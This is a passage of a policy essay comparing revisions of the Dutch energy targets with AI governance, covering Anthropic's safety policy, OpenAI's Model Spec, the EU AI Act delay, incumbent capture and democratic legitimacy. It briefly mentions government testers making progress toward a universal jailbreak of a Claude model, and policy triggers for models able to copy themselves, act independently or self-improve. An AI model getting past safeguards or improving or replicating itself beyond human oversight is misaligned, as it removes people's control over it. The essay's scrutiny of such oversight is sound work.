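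Anthropic's research threshold has been less stable, with revisions in April and July. It is now crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it enough to keep the total pace the same, because the trend might then simply continue. That is defensible if the danger is runaway progress, but less reassuring to someone who worries that people will stop understanding research that machines do.

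The policy still has practical effects. Anthropic activated part of it in November 2026, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI meant the February 2025 version to cover every reason a model should refuse a request, and included default guidance on tone and formatting.

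On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept firm boundaries but removed much of the detailed advice on style. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made the changes because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

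This comes closer to second-order learning than a lowered target does. OpenAI changed its idea of what such a document is for, from anticipating cases to explaining what should guide a model in cases nobody anticipated. It had told readers to expect updates, but it had not tied this one to any particular result, and it decided alone. The new approach is also harder to check. An outsider can test in an afternoon whether a model follows a formatting rule, but two reasonable testers may disagree about whether an answer showed care. The Dutch platform that promised to "make the electricity supply more sustainable" had the same problem. This hardly matters for style, but it would matter a great deal for the firm boundaries, so those are the part to watch in future versions.

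### The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products, which already had an extra year.

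The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the Commission wanted to streamline existing laws, reduce compliance costs and give businesses more time to adjust. There were also practical delays: the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards on how companies should comply, and many governments had not yet set up their authorities.

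So there was evidence that outsiders could check. But the Act already allowed the Commission to write common specifications itself if standards were late, and nobody had said in 2024 that late standards would postpone the duties. The Commission may have judged that it could not produce good specifications in time either, though it had known about the risk for two years.

The Omnibus is the best of the AI cases in terms of who decided, because the Commission proposed the change and the two institutions that had passed the Act had to agree to it. The Council accepted the European Parliament's position on 29 June 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Companies that wanted to obey the law had to prepare for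 both dates until almost the last week. Those that had done nothing were no worse off, which could encourage companies to wait again in 2027.

Parliament and the Council improved on the Commission's proposal in one respect. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two new dates. The legislators kept only the dates. Tying a revision to a condition usually makes it more honest, but this condition would have rewarded slow standard-writing, and many of the people who write the standards work for the companies that must follow them.

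The postponement will also have effects beyond 2027, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a later deadline instead. A firm that sells exam-marking software now has another 16 months to bring more of it under the exemption.

### The cases side by side

| Revision | Condition stated in advance? | Evidence | Who decided | Replacement |
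|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch 2020 targets (2010) | No | Cost; nothing on the climate | A newly elected coalition | Lower European targets, including a binding 14% for renewables |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (February 2026) | Yes, a reckless competitor | An expected race; no claim that the condition was met | The board, after consulting the trust | More reporting; delays in some competitive situations |
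| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | No, only a general expectation of updates | An argument about more capable models | OpenAI | Five values within firm boundaries |
| AI Act's high-risk duties (July 2026) | No; the Act had another remedy for late standards | Late standards and unready authorities | Parliament and Council | The same duties, 12 or 16 months later |

None of the four revisions passes completely. The two public ones had the most legitimate decision-makers, but both came late or with little explanation. The two companies explain themselves at greater length, but both can change their commitments without anyone else's agreement. Only Anthropic had stated a condition, so outsiders can say exactly how its revision fell short. A test like this can therefore give the harshest results for whoever wrote down the most, and it would not apply to a company that never promised to pause.

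### What safeguards cost in flexibility

A floor is a level of commitment that nobody may go below. After the Dutch government gave up its 20% renewable energy target, the target for 2020 moved from 14% to 16% and back, but it never fell below 14% because European law did not allow that. The floor also had a cost, since the government paid Denmark for renewable energy statistics to reach the required figure. In AI, a floor can bind people to a mistaken idea. Anthropic's first policy would have triggered stricter protection once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and act independently. A year later the company concluded that those abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not call for it. Had the trigger been a floor, Anthropic would have spent effort on protection it thought unnecessary. Floors therefore work better for results and duties, such as informing people affected by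 an incident, than for technical measures or test scores.

Fixed review dates keep a goal from drifting unexamined and give everyone time to prepare. But they can lead to hurried work, as Anthropic's three-month test interval shows, and they let lobbyists time their efforts. A review date also needs a standard for the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying its next model by six weeks, Amodei said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders know when the company will decide but cannot tell what would satisfy it.

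Publishing reasons is the least burdensome option. California's transparency law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Officials and companies lose a little time and may have to leave out security details. The weakness is that the reasons don't have to be convincing. Anthropic gave a reason for every change described above, but a reader who finds one unconvincing can only complain, not stop the change.

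Requiring an outside body to consent to changes is the strongest safeguard and the slowest. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, longer than some models stay at the frontier. If Anthropic had needed consent for its insider change in May 2025, it would have had to postpone its new model or protect it against insiders. Supporters of consent would say the requirement is meant to force that choice. But a body without enough expertise might refuse sensible changes because refusing is safer for it, and a developer that has found a flaw in its own procedure should not have to keep following it for half a year.

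Requiring consent only to loosen a commitment would remove part of the burden, because a developer or ministry could then tighten one at once. It is not always clear whether a change loosens or tightens a commitment. Anthropic's July revision narrowed the circumstances in which its research threshold applies, but the company presented it as bringing the definition closer to what it had always meant. The outside body would have to settle such cases too, preferably within 30 days. In an emergency, the developer could suspend a requirement immediately, but the suspension would lapse after 60 days unless the body agreed to it.

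The invented 2030 goal for public services, which must show in a yearly drill that they can change AI supplier or work without AI, could carry a revision clause along these lines:

- The ministry reviews the goal in 2028, and may tighten it at any time.
- It may loosen the goal only if more than a third of services fail the drill two years running, and the national audit office confirms that they made a serious attempt.
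- If the ministry comes to think that the goal itself is mistaken, it publishes its case, and the audit office collects responses from the services and their users.
- Either kind of change needs a vote in parliament, and the new goal must have a number and a date.

The clause covers both kinds of learning. Repeated failure in the drills points to a problem with the means or the level of ambition, and the ministry can state in advance how much failure would justify a revision. It cannot set such a threshold for changing the aim, so in that case the clause only specifies who must hear the argument. Suppose the ministry finds in 2029 that suppliers have become interchangeable and that the real risk to services is that their staff have forgotten how to do the work. A drill that lets a service pass by changing supplier would then measure the wrong thing. The ministry would have to keep running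 that drill for some months while it made its case, and it could use the time to try out a better drill.

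## Detecting and limiting capture by incumbents

A revision clause protects a goal only if the people who apply it are independent of the companies the goal is meant to change. In 2008 Florian Kern and Adrian Smith doubted that the Dutch energy programme met this condition. They credited the ministry with considerable achievements, but warned that its approach risked capture by the existing energy regime and so undermined the original ambition to change how the energy system was built.

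Capture can happen without bribes or bad faith. Officials who want to change an industry depend on it for information and money, and companies that readily supply both gain a good deal of influence.

### The evidence from the Dutch programme

Smith and Kern had set out much of the evidence in 2007. The ministry turned to its existing contacts in the energy sector and appointed a business representative to chair every platform. The chairs then found the other members, and business unsurprisingly ended up with nearly half the seats. Stichting Natuur en Milieu, a Dutch environmental foundation, was the only environmental organisation that took an active part, while the others kept their distance. The large energy companies Shell, Essent, Electrabel and Gasunie were prominent in the taskforce.

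The business-led platforms proposed experiments, and the ministry chose among the proposals using its ordinary criteria for near-market technologies: costs and benefits, strength of demand, whether companies would invest, and likelihood of success. These criteria work against the purpose of a transition experiment. If an energy company already wants to invest in a project that will probably work, the project is unlikely to threaten the rest of its business.

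Smith and Kern found little sign that the programme had influenced energy policy beyond research and development. The government had not introduced any tax or regulation to pressure the regime into a transition. Smith and Kern concluded that existing interests had influenced the new policy language more than it had influenced them.

These observations are sound, and the designers of the method confirmed that business dominated, though it was against their own interest to do so. They are weaker evidence of capture. The seats show who had the opportunity to bend the process, but showing that they used it would require knowing what the ministry would have funded without them. It might have funded much the same things. The ministry set the criteria and made the final choices itself, and one of its officials told Smith and Kern that the work would "always remain a sideshow" unless it connected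 with the liberalisation of energy markets.

The state also had its own reasons to favour fossil fuels. *The role of incumbents in the Dutch energy transition* (Smink, 2016) cites an estimate that a fifth of the national budget came from fossil fuel activities, so the economics ministry had reason to value gas even without persuasion from Shell.

The incumbents also disagreed among themselves. When the taskforce proposed a nuclear plant, the companies on the platforms did not support it. The interviews date from early 2006, only about a year after the first experiments began, and the harshest judgements came from people with a stake in the outcome. One researcher who had helped devise the method said that the taskforce's members "obstruct radical change more or less consciously", but he or she had a motive to blame the people applying it when it went badly. Kern and Smith's word "risks" therefore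 fits the evidence. There is strong evidence that the programme leaned towards incumbents, but little that incumbents caused this against the ministry's wishes.

### How incumbents bend a process

Control of the agenda is the easiest method of capture to overlook, because nobody has to win an argument. In 2006, after little public debate, the programme was about to set up a working group on carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide and pumping it underground. Members of such a group discuss where and how to store the gas, not whether the country should burn less fossil fuel. A campaigner told Smith and Kern that this illustrated "the total corruption of the transition by the vested interests". That was an exaggeration, since storage can cut emissions and most people involved in the programme accepted it as an option. But people outside the programme had no good opportunity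 to object before the group started work.

Incumbents also tend to prefer options that fit what they already own. The gas platform aimed to make the Netherlands the most sustainable gas country in Europe, which assumes it will remain a gas country. Kemp and colleagues list six of the platform's experiments. Three put natural gas into vehicles, one tried small household units that generate heat and electricity, usually from gas, and another delivered carbon dioxide to greenhouses. Only one, a biogas heating project in a polder, clearly replaced natural gas. Each project had some merit. Gas buses, for example, are cleaner than old diesel ones. But companies propose what they know how to do, and half of all the supported projects concerned gas.

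People can use vague language to deflect criticism. Transition management was defined loosely enough for nine ministries to approve it, which also let people narrow its meaning. Some began using the S-shaped curve, which had represented the replacement of a whole system, to represent the spread of a single low-carbon technology. Critics who demanded an energy transition could then expect to be told that the country already had one.

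By 2012, after the programme had closed, the energy companies were using its language with ease. For *Discursive regime dynamics in the Dutch energy transition* (2014), Bosman, Loorbach and colleagues held 13 formal interviews, mostly with large utilities and their trade association. The interviewees accepted that a transition was under way and that climate change was the main reason for it. But they said cutting carbon was only one of three aims, alongside security and affordability. They also said that the market should decide and that the European emissions trading system should lead. The three aims were the programme's own, "clean, affordable and secure". The ministry had used them to set a direction, and the companies now cited security and affordability as reasons for caution about cutting carbon. Someone at Essent said it would take "some magic trick" to supply all energy from wind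 turbines.

Relying on emissions trading also put little pressure on companies at the time, because a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cost less than ten euros in 2012. Still, the companies' preference for it was not necessarily cynical. Environmental organisations had joined companies in asking for the same system in the 2003 manifesto, but they had also asked for clear long-term ceilings. Bosman and colleagues' interviews cover only one point in time, and the researchers had to interpret what people meant, though they checked their quotations with the interviewees. They also found contradictions that might weaken the storyline. For example, the companies wanted the government to create good conditions for low-carbon investment but not to intervene in the market.

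Incumbents' least visible method is cooperation. Smink's slides, from when she worked for Stichting Natuur en Milieu, summarise her doctoral research on biofuels, biomethane, bottle deposits and LED lighting, based on interviews, policy documents and newspaper articles. Incumbents in her cases rarely just said no. When the government considered making oil companies blend biofuel into their products, the industry helped write the sustainability criteria for biofuels. It also pointed to the government's own doubts about biofuels, and oil and car companies presented research showing that biofuels led to higher emissions. The press heard that Dutch tax money would flow abroad.

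Some of these objections were fair, since certain biofuels do harm the climate, for instance when farmers clear forest to grow them. An official cannot dismiss an objection just because it comes from an oil company. Packaging companies that disliked bottle deposits used a different tactic and offered their own collection scheme for plastic waste, Plastic Heroes. The government then had to compare two systems, which takes time. The Netherlands put a deposit on small plastic bottles only in 2021.

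Cooperation by incumbents can also speed up change. The gas industry wrote an action plan for biomethane that included funding, because existing gas pipes can carry biomethane. Smink therefore advises officials to work out whether a company is speeding up change or engaging in *meestribbelen*, a Dutch word for going along with something while deliberately slowing it down.

### The designers' reply

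Kemp and colleagues admitted in 2007 that established companies had too much influence, and called the role of the taskforce "dubious", but they still defended involving these companies. Incumbents have the money and the engineers, and some of the coalitions would not have formed without them. The designers also hoped that companies with investments in new technology would lobby for the taxes and regulations that a transition needs, which governments find hard to pass when established interests oppose them. Despite its faults, the taskforce had got the attention of senior politicians.

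The argument that the Dutch needed incumbents' money is partly right. Subsidies covered only about an eighth of the cost of the experiments. In Rotterdam, nobody could have piped waste heat from the port's factories to houses without the factories. But Germany expanded renewable electricity much faster than the Netherlands with money from farmers and groups of citizens, who invested because the government guaranteed them a price for their power. The Dutch needed incumbents' money partly because of how they had chosen to fund the work.

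The designers' reply gives a good reason to include a company in an experiment that needs its pipes or engineers, but a much weaker reason to let its managers chair the group that decides which paths the country explores.

The hope for a new lobby came true only in part. The best example of such lobbying is the 2003 manifesto, in which companies asked for a rule that would cost polluters money. But by 2007 the designers themselves saw none of the changes in tax and environmental policy they thought necessary. Whatever support the companies gave the programme did not save it when the government changed in 2010.

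The designers also pointed out that some outsiders, such as the Consumentenbond, had declined to take part. Their refusal helps explain why outsiders were missing, but not why companies held the chairs.

Frontier AI strengthens the case for involving incumbents, but it also increases the risk of capture. An independent engineer can inspect a gas boiler, but nobody outside a frontier developer can examine its unreleased models without permission. The developers know that any government that wants to regulate these models will need their help.

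### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) outlined a law for companies like his own. It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without people setting the pace. There would also be some control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

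The speed limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. It is reasonable to ask what rivals stand to gain when they agree this quickly.

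David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he objected to applying safety rules to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what he attributes to the leading models. He argued that smaller developers would then have to obey rules written for the most advanced systems, and that rich companies could absorb the cost more easily.

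Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups gain from light rules, but the economics are correct, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of the research budget of a company that spends $10 billion on research, and 20% for one that spends $50 million.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September the former czar said the companies may slow down if they wish, and that product liability should discipline AI instead of a system of approvals. She notes that Europe's strict liability rules begin to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability is hard for incumbents to capture, because courts apply the same rule to every company after something goes wrong. But because it applies only after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns,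 it suits faulty products better than catastrophes.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that the companies will escape binding rules altogether. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei comparing the independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to banking supervision. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them, but METR has no such power behind it. Karpf also remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

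The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticised the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he revised the comparison in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), with the car slowing only to 85. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. On that assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, if no work on the next model continued in the meantime.

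Sacks and these critics could both be right about the same law. It could burden small developers with paperwork while hardly slowing the large ones, and the companies that proposed it would then gain from both weaker competition and light regulation.

### Telling a self-serving rule from a sound one

A company profiting from a rule it supports is weak evidence of capture. Airlines benefit when passengers trust aircraft inspections, but the inspections are still a good idea. Judging a rule requires evidence that would look different if the companies behind it were mainly protecting themselves.

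Who has to comply with a rule is part of the evidence about whether it protects incumbents. Suppose Anthropic is 120 days ahead of a rival, and each required wait delays a company's next model by 75 days. (The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the older model.) If the law makes every large developer wait, both companies lose 75 days per generation and Anthropic stays 120 days ahead. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, as under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the rival loses nothing while it is behind. It would be 45 days behind after one generation and 30 days ahead after two. Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to choose the second version to protect its lead.

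The version of the rule that freezes the ranking of developers could still be safer, because a model just behind the frontier can also speed up research. A rule can therefore favour its authors and be justified. In that case, a government should look for another way to remove the advantage, such as making the leader share its safety techniques.

The threshold has the same problem. Raising it to 10^27 operations would address Sacks's complaint, but Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that, so the change would exempt both the small developers and the company that Sacks accuses. Legislators could instead combine a test of what a model can do with an exemption for companies with small research budgets.

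The most informative test is to offer the companies behind a rule a version that doesn't give them an advantage. The law could charge developers a levy in proportion to their revenue and use it to pay for everyone's audits. The regulator could appoint the evaluators inside each company and set the thresholds without company representatives taking part. If Anthropic supported these changes, the accusation of capture would be much weaker. If it praised the law in public but lobbied against the changes in private, Sacks would have a strong case. The September essay acknowledges that people have accused the company of regulatory capture before, so Amodei has good reason to want such a test.

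Support from people with no commercial stake is also some evidence against capture. Häggström does not run an AI company and wants far stricter limits than Amodei does, so the idea of slowing down is clearly not just an invention of the market leaders. But his support for a slowdown is not evidence that the particular thresholds are fair.

A rise in an incumbent's share price is ambiguous evidence of capture. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors may have expected the law to keep rivals out, but they may also have liked the company's caution, or the shares may have been recovering. A fall in smaller rivals' shares on the same day would be stronger evidence.

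### Warning signs and remedies

Officials can look for several signs of capture by incumbents while a process is under way. The table compares the Dutch energy programme with the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments of September 2026.

| Warning sign | Dutch energy programme | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents run the process | Business chairs on the platforms; the head of Shell Netherlands led the taskforce | Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft |
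| Critics are missing | Most environmental groups kept their distance | No researcher, campaign group or consumer body signed |
| The plan stops nothing | No end date for any polluting technology | No practice that companies must give up |
| The participants control the test | Experiments had to attract business investment | Each company hires its own auditor |

None of these signs is proof, and a hurried process with honest people in it might show all four.

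The most obvious remedy is to limit the number of seats incumbents can hold. The Dutch platforms had no such limit, but the buildings platform came close to balance anyway, with as many members from NGOs as from business. According to Kemp and colleagues, all three of its paths concerned institutions and incentives for saving energy, as one would hope from a more balanced group, while other platforms mostly chose technologies. But it obtained a subsidy for only one experiment, about 1% of the money, perhaps partly because it started late. Seat limits seem to change what a group proposes, but they do little if someone else allocates the budget by the old criteria.

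Public funding for outsiders has a longer record elsewhere. Since the 1980s California has paid consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to decisions about utilities, and recovered the cost from the utilities and their customers. This has kept experienced critics involved for decades, but groups are paid only afterwards, so they need money to start with. The European Union pays organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment to help write technical standards. These organisations can comment but not vote, since voting is left to the national standards bodies, so the funding gives them only part of what they need. Smink notes that incumbents are strongly represented on standards committees. Companies will rely on such standards to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

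Publishing dissent takes very little effort. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and the minority votes have given useful hints of later rate changes. Knowing about the quarrel between the Dutch taskforce and the platforms over the nuclear plant would have helped members of parliament in the same way. An AI advisory body could let any member attach a page of objections to its report. Some members would then write for their supporters instead of trying to persuade their colleagues, but readers could see where members really agreed.

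The EU tried outside chairs when it had independent experts lead the drafting of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta's refusal to sign is mild evidence that the companies did not simply get what they wanted. But those chairs worked from obligations already fixed in law. An outside chair of a Dutch platform would have had to defend a much vaguer goal against people who knew more about gas than the chair did.

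The Dutch programme never had a phase-out list, but the Netherlands later adopted one for coal. A 2019 law bans its use for generating electricity from 2030 and set earlier dates for the oldest plants. The energy companies RWE and Uniper sued for compensation, and a court in The Hague rejected their claims in 2022. A company that opposes a dated ban has to do so openly, where others can answer it. In AI, the EU has banned certain uses since February 2025, including social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. A list for frontier developers would cover practices inside the companies, such as using a new model for AI research before any outsider has tested it, and Amodei's wait would be a modest first entry.

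Smink also advises officials to write down their own ideas before the companies arrive, invite a wide range of contributors, and keep expertise in house. She does not report a trial of this advice, but Britain offers some evidence for keeping expertise in house. Staff at its AI Security Institute test frontier models themselves, and they made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic's outside testers had failed to find one. A government with such a team does not have to take a developer's word for how safe a model is, though most countries would have to share a team.

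## Making the process democratically legitimate

Keeping companies from bending the process leaves open who has the right to run it. Even an arena of fifteen honest, independent people sets a direction for millions who did not choose them. Loorbach and Kemp, who helped design transition management, recognised this. They wrote that redefining society's leading visions is "by definition not a democratic process" and that strategic actors should therefore do it in an arena. In the same paper, they say that society sets the goals, the political process legitimises the programme, and the approach is a new framework for politics, not a substitute for it.

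### The argument for a selected group

The argument, pieced together from their paper, is roughly that replacing an energy system takes 25 to 50 years and so outlasts many governments. Politicians face an election every few years, so they prefer measures that bring benefits before the next one. People who face no election can look further ahead, so on this argument a small group of them should work out the direction, and politicians can approve the resulting programme.

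Elections shorten politicians' horizons. In 2010, for example, the Dutch coalition dropped the 2020 targets, mainly because of their cost. But parliaments have made some long commitments. A German parliament passed the 1990 law that got wind turbines built, and a Dutch one voted in 2019 to end coal power by 2030. Elected politicians find it hard to impose a cost now for a benefit later, and a vision written by fifteen people does not remove that cost.

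Some people take the argument further and say that climate change may require suspending democracy temporarily. Andy Stirling, co-director of the STEPS Centre, a research centre at the University of Sussex, argues against this idea in a paper. He sees democratic struggle as an essential part of sustainability and draws hope from unruly changes such as the release from colonialism and patriarchy. Loorbach and Kemp proposed nothing as drastic as suspending democracy, but Stirling's examples count against their assumption that large changes need a small group to direct them.

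It is also doubtful that a selected group plans further ahead than a parliament. The Dutch taskforce did not face voters, yet it proposed quick fixes such as a nuclear plant. Company executives do not face elections either, but they usually have shareholders, who may want results every three months.

The phrase "by definition" obscures the difference between drafting a direction and deciding whether to adopt it. Fifteen people drafting a text are not a democracy, but neither is a committee drafting a constitution. Few people object to the committee, because others vote on its draft and can reject it. A small group may well be the best way to write a direction, but that doesn't mean the group should decide whether to adopt it.

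The argument depends on whether the later political approval is real, and in the Dutch case it was weak. The government told parliament about its ambitions for 2050, but politicians were not supposed to judge the policy by its soft goals. Public concerns reached the programme mainly through an "intervision group" of respected people, most of them from outside the energy sector. Most had been involved in politics, several as ministers. Loorbach and Kemp admit that local communities were "not really involved". Involving them would have let the platform hear directly from villagers how they felt about a biomass plant next door, rather than relying on a former minister's guess. Loorbach and Kemp also suggest that the programme may have paid too little attention to the risks of new technologies and to whether people would accept them.

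The weak mandate also made the programme easier to close. Verhagen abolished the steering body by decree. A later government can also abolish a body set up by law, but it has to defend the repeal in parliament.

### What the participants thought democracy required

In *Policy design without democracy?* (2009), the political scientist Carolyn Hendriks asked how people inside the programme understood their work in democratic terms. She observed that debates about managing transitions had been "curiously silent on democratic matters". Among the participants she found several "democratic storylines", or implicit accounts of how reforms should come about, who should take part and how the reformers should answer to the public.

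The dominant storyline combined elite theory with technocracy. On this view, prominent people with the right knowledge should set the course, and questions about knowledge come before questions about democracy. Other participants drew on representative democracy, in which elected politicians grant the mandate and are accountable for the result, or on interest-group pluralism, in which organised interests compete and bargain.

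The storylines help to explain why the Consumentenbond thought it knew too little to join. That is a good reason only if participation should depend on knowledge. A pluralist would have wanted it to take part because it represents households, even if it knew little about gas turbines.

Hendriks's evidence is about how participants understood their work, so it doesn't show that they would have defied an elected politician who asked for something else. It does fit her earlier article, *On inclusion and network governance* (2008), which concluded that elites from industry and government dominated the partnerships at the expense of broader democratic engagement. She argued there that such networks should include both functional and descriptive representatives of the people they may affect. Functional representatives, such as a consumer organisation, speak for a role, while descriptive representatives,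 such as households picked by lot, resemble the affected population.

In the 2009 article, Hendriks looked for better connections between transition bodies and a democracy with many centres. The Dutch programme could have used quite ordinary ones. Parliament could have voted on the 28 paths. Each platform could have explained in public why it dropped an option, and a town council could have had the right to question a platform about an experiment on the town's land. The arena could still have held its early discussions in private.

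### Who manages, and for whom

In *CAUTION! Transitions ahead* (2007), Shove and Walker asked who the transition managers are, on what authority they act and on whose behalf. They thought the literature on transition management made these political questions hard to see.

Someone has to decide what the system is before anyone can manage it, and Shove and Walker regard that decision as already political. They mention the replacement of cesspools by sewers, which depended on particular ideas about hygiene gaining political power. A ministry that sets up an arena makes a similar decision when it chooses the subject. If the subject is "AI in schools", the members will discuss AI, but if it is "children who fall behind", they might spend the evening on class sizes.

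Shove and Walker add that managers belong to the system they want to change, which limits what they can see of it. The people they invite are limited in the same way, because their ideas of the future come from the present. Inviting more people may not help, since participants can feel that the process has absorbed their dissent without answering it. Agreeing on the wording of a goal also settles little. Kemp and Loorbach wanted systems that were more "socially benign", and Shove and Walker ask for whom. Participants would disagree even about whether "benign" means more equal.

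Shove and Walker also cautioned that some transitions spread without any shared vision behind them, as air conditioning did in places that had always managed without it. They doubted that gentle, repeated adjustment could divert such transitions. Generative AI spread in a similar way, reaching schools and offices before any public body had worked out what it wanted from the technology.

Rotmans and Kemp (2008), in *Detour Ahead*, replied that "managing" means adjusting, adapting and influencing, not command and control. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the designers want to control a whole society. It helps less with the question of authority, because the people doing the influencing still affect society's direction. Gentle influence can even be harder to contest than an order, because it is easier to identify who gave an order. The critics, Shove and Walker (2008), responded in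 the same journal issue with *Transition Management (TM) and the politics of shape shifting*.

*See no evil, hear no evil* (Jhagroe and Loorbach, 2015), a later defence based on the redevelopment of Rotterdam's city ports, argues that working outside the official institutions can itself be democratic by creating space for a different kind of democratic governance. That is plausible where the institutions have lost touch with people, as the council had in the Rotterdam neighbourhood of Carnisse. But space for debate doesn't give anyone the authority to decide, and Loorbach was defending a method he had helped to design.

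By 2022, researchers publishing through DRIFT, the institute that runs many of the arenas, had accepted much of the criticism. In *Biting the bullet*, de Geus, Wittmayer and Vogelzang (2022) wrote that in twenty years the field had "never adequately addressed" it. They compared six European cities that used transition management to draw up plans for cutting carbon by 2050, and discussed how fuzzy participation was and how policy options narrowed along the way. Their framework is meant to help organisers gain legitimacy within liberal democracy while keeping the method's "radical core". These aims conflict, because a council that has to approve every proposal will tend to remove whatever upsets its voters, while one that approves nothing cannot be held accountable for the result.

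### Asking 28,000 citizens

Dutch governments have since asked citizens directly about energy. *Who is listening?* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) compares seven online consultations held between 2022 and 2024. About 28,000 people advised three municipalities, two regions, a ministry and the national parliament on how to reach their sustainable energy targets.

Each participant took the role of a policymaker. The screen offered options such as insulation, rooftop solar panels and wind turbines, each with a slider running from nothing to the maximum. Dials immediately showed how the choices affected the target and, depending on the case, other factors such as cost or land use. Where the target was fixed, participants could not continue unless their plan met it.

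In all seven consultations, most participants worried about climate change and supported their government's target. This weakens the claim that long-term policy needs protection from the public, although people who care about energy are probably more likely to take part. Participants differed over how to meet the target. Wind and solar power on land ranked in the upper half in the two national consultations, but mostly near the bottom in the local and regional ones. National participants often mentioned security of supply, while local participants wrote about landscape, health and the character of their village.

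Five of the consultations asked whose input the government should put first. Between 20% and 30% of participants said experts, and about as many said residents. The largest group, 42% to 58%, wanted the government to prioritise both. Few of them would have found their views reflected in the storyline that dominated the old energy programme.

The governments listened in different ways:

- Members of the national parliament mostly used their briefing to check their own ideas about their voters. A ministry official said that the way citizens talk about energy independence had not been on the ministry's radar, and that this was useful in discussing the national energy plan.
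- In Flevoland an official used the results to describe how each recommendation in the regional strategy related to citizens' values.
- Gelderland also held a citizens' assembly, which was supposed to build on the consultation but hardly used it. One official thought that 150 satisfied people who told others about it were a success in themselves.
- In Eemnes an alderman told the regional media that residents did not want wind turbines, which was blunter than anything in the results.
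- In Wijk bij Duurstede only about a quarter of participants turned out to be firmly against turbines. Councillors whose own view proved less common than they had expected questioned whether the process was fair.

Governments learned from the results or cited them when convenient, and de Vries and colleagues give no example of a target that changed. Participants noticed this in Wijk bij Duurstede, which had dropped its own short-term target while designing the consultation. Only the national government's target for 2050 remained, and many residents felt pushed towards turbines. There, 40% said that wide participation would make the government's decisions easier to accept, compared with 60% in the consultation for parliament. De Vries and colleagues attribute the lower local ratings largely to decisions that higher levels of government had already made.

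Three of the four researchers have a financial interest in Populytics, the company that sells the consultation method. This is a reason to treat their praise for the method more cautiously than their finding that governments made limited use of the answers.

### What the public has said about AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, made an early attempt to ask the public how an AI model should behave. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population. The participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should act and could add their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training, and trained a small experimental model on it. About half of the public's list overlapped with the company's own. The model performed about as well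 as one trained on the company's list and showed less social bias.

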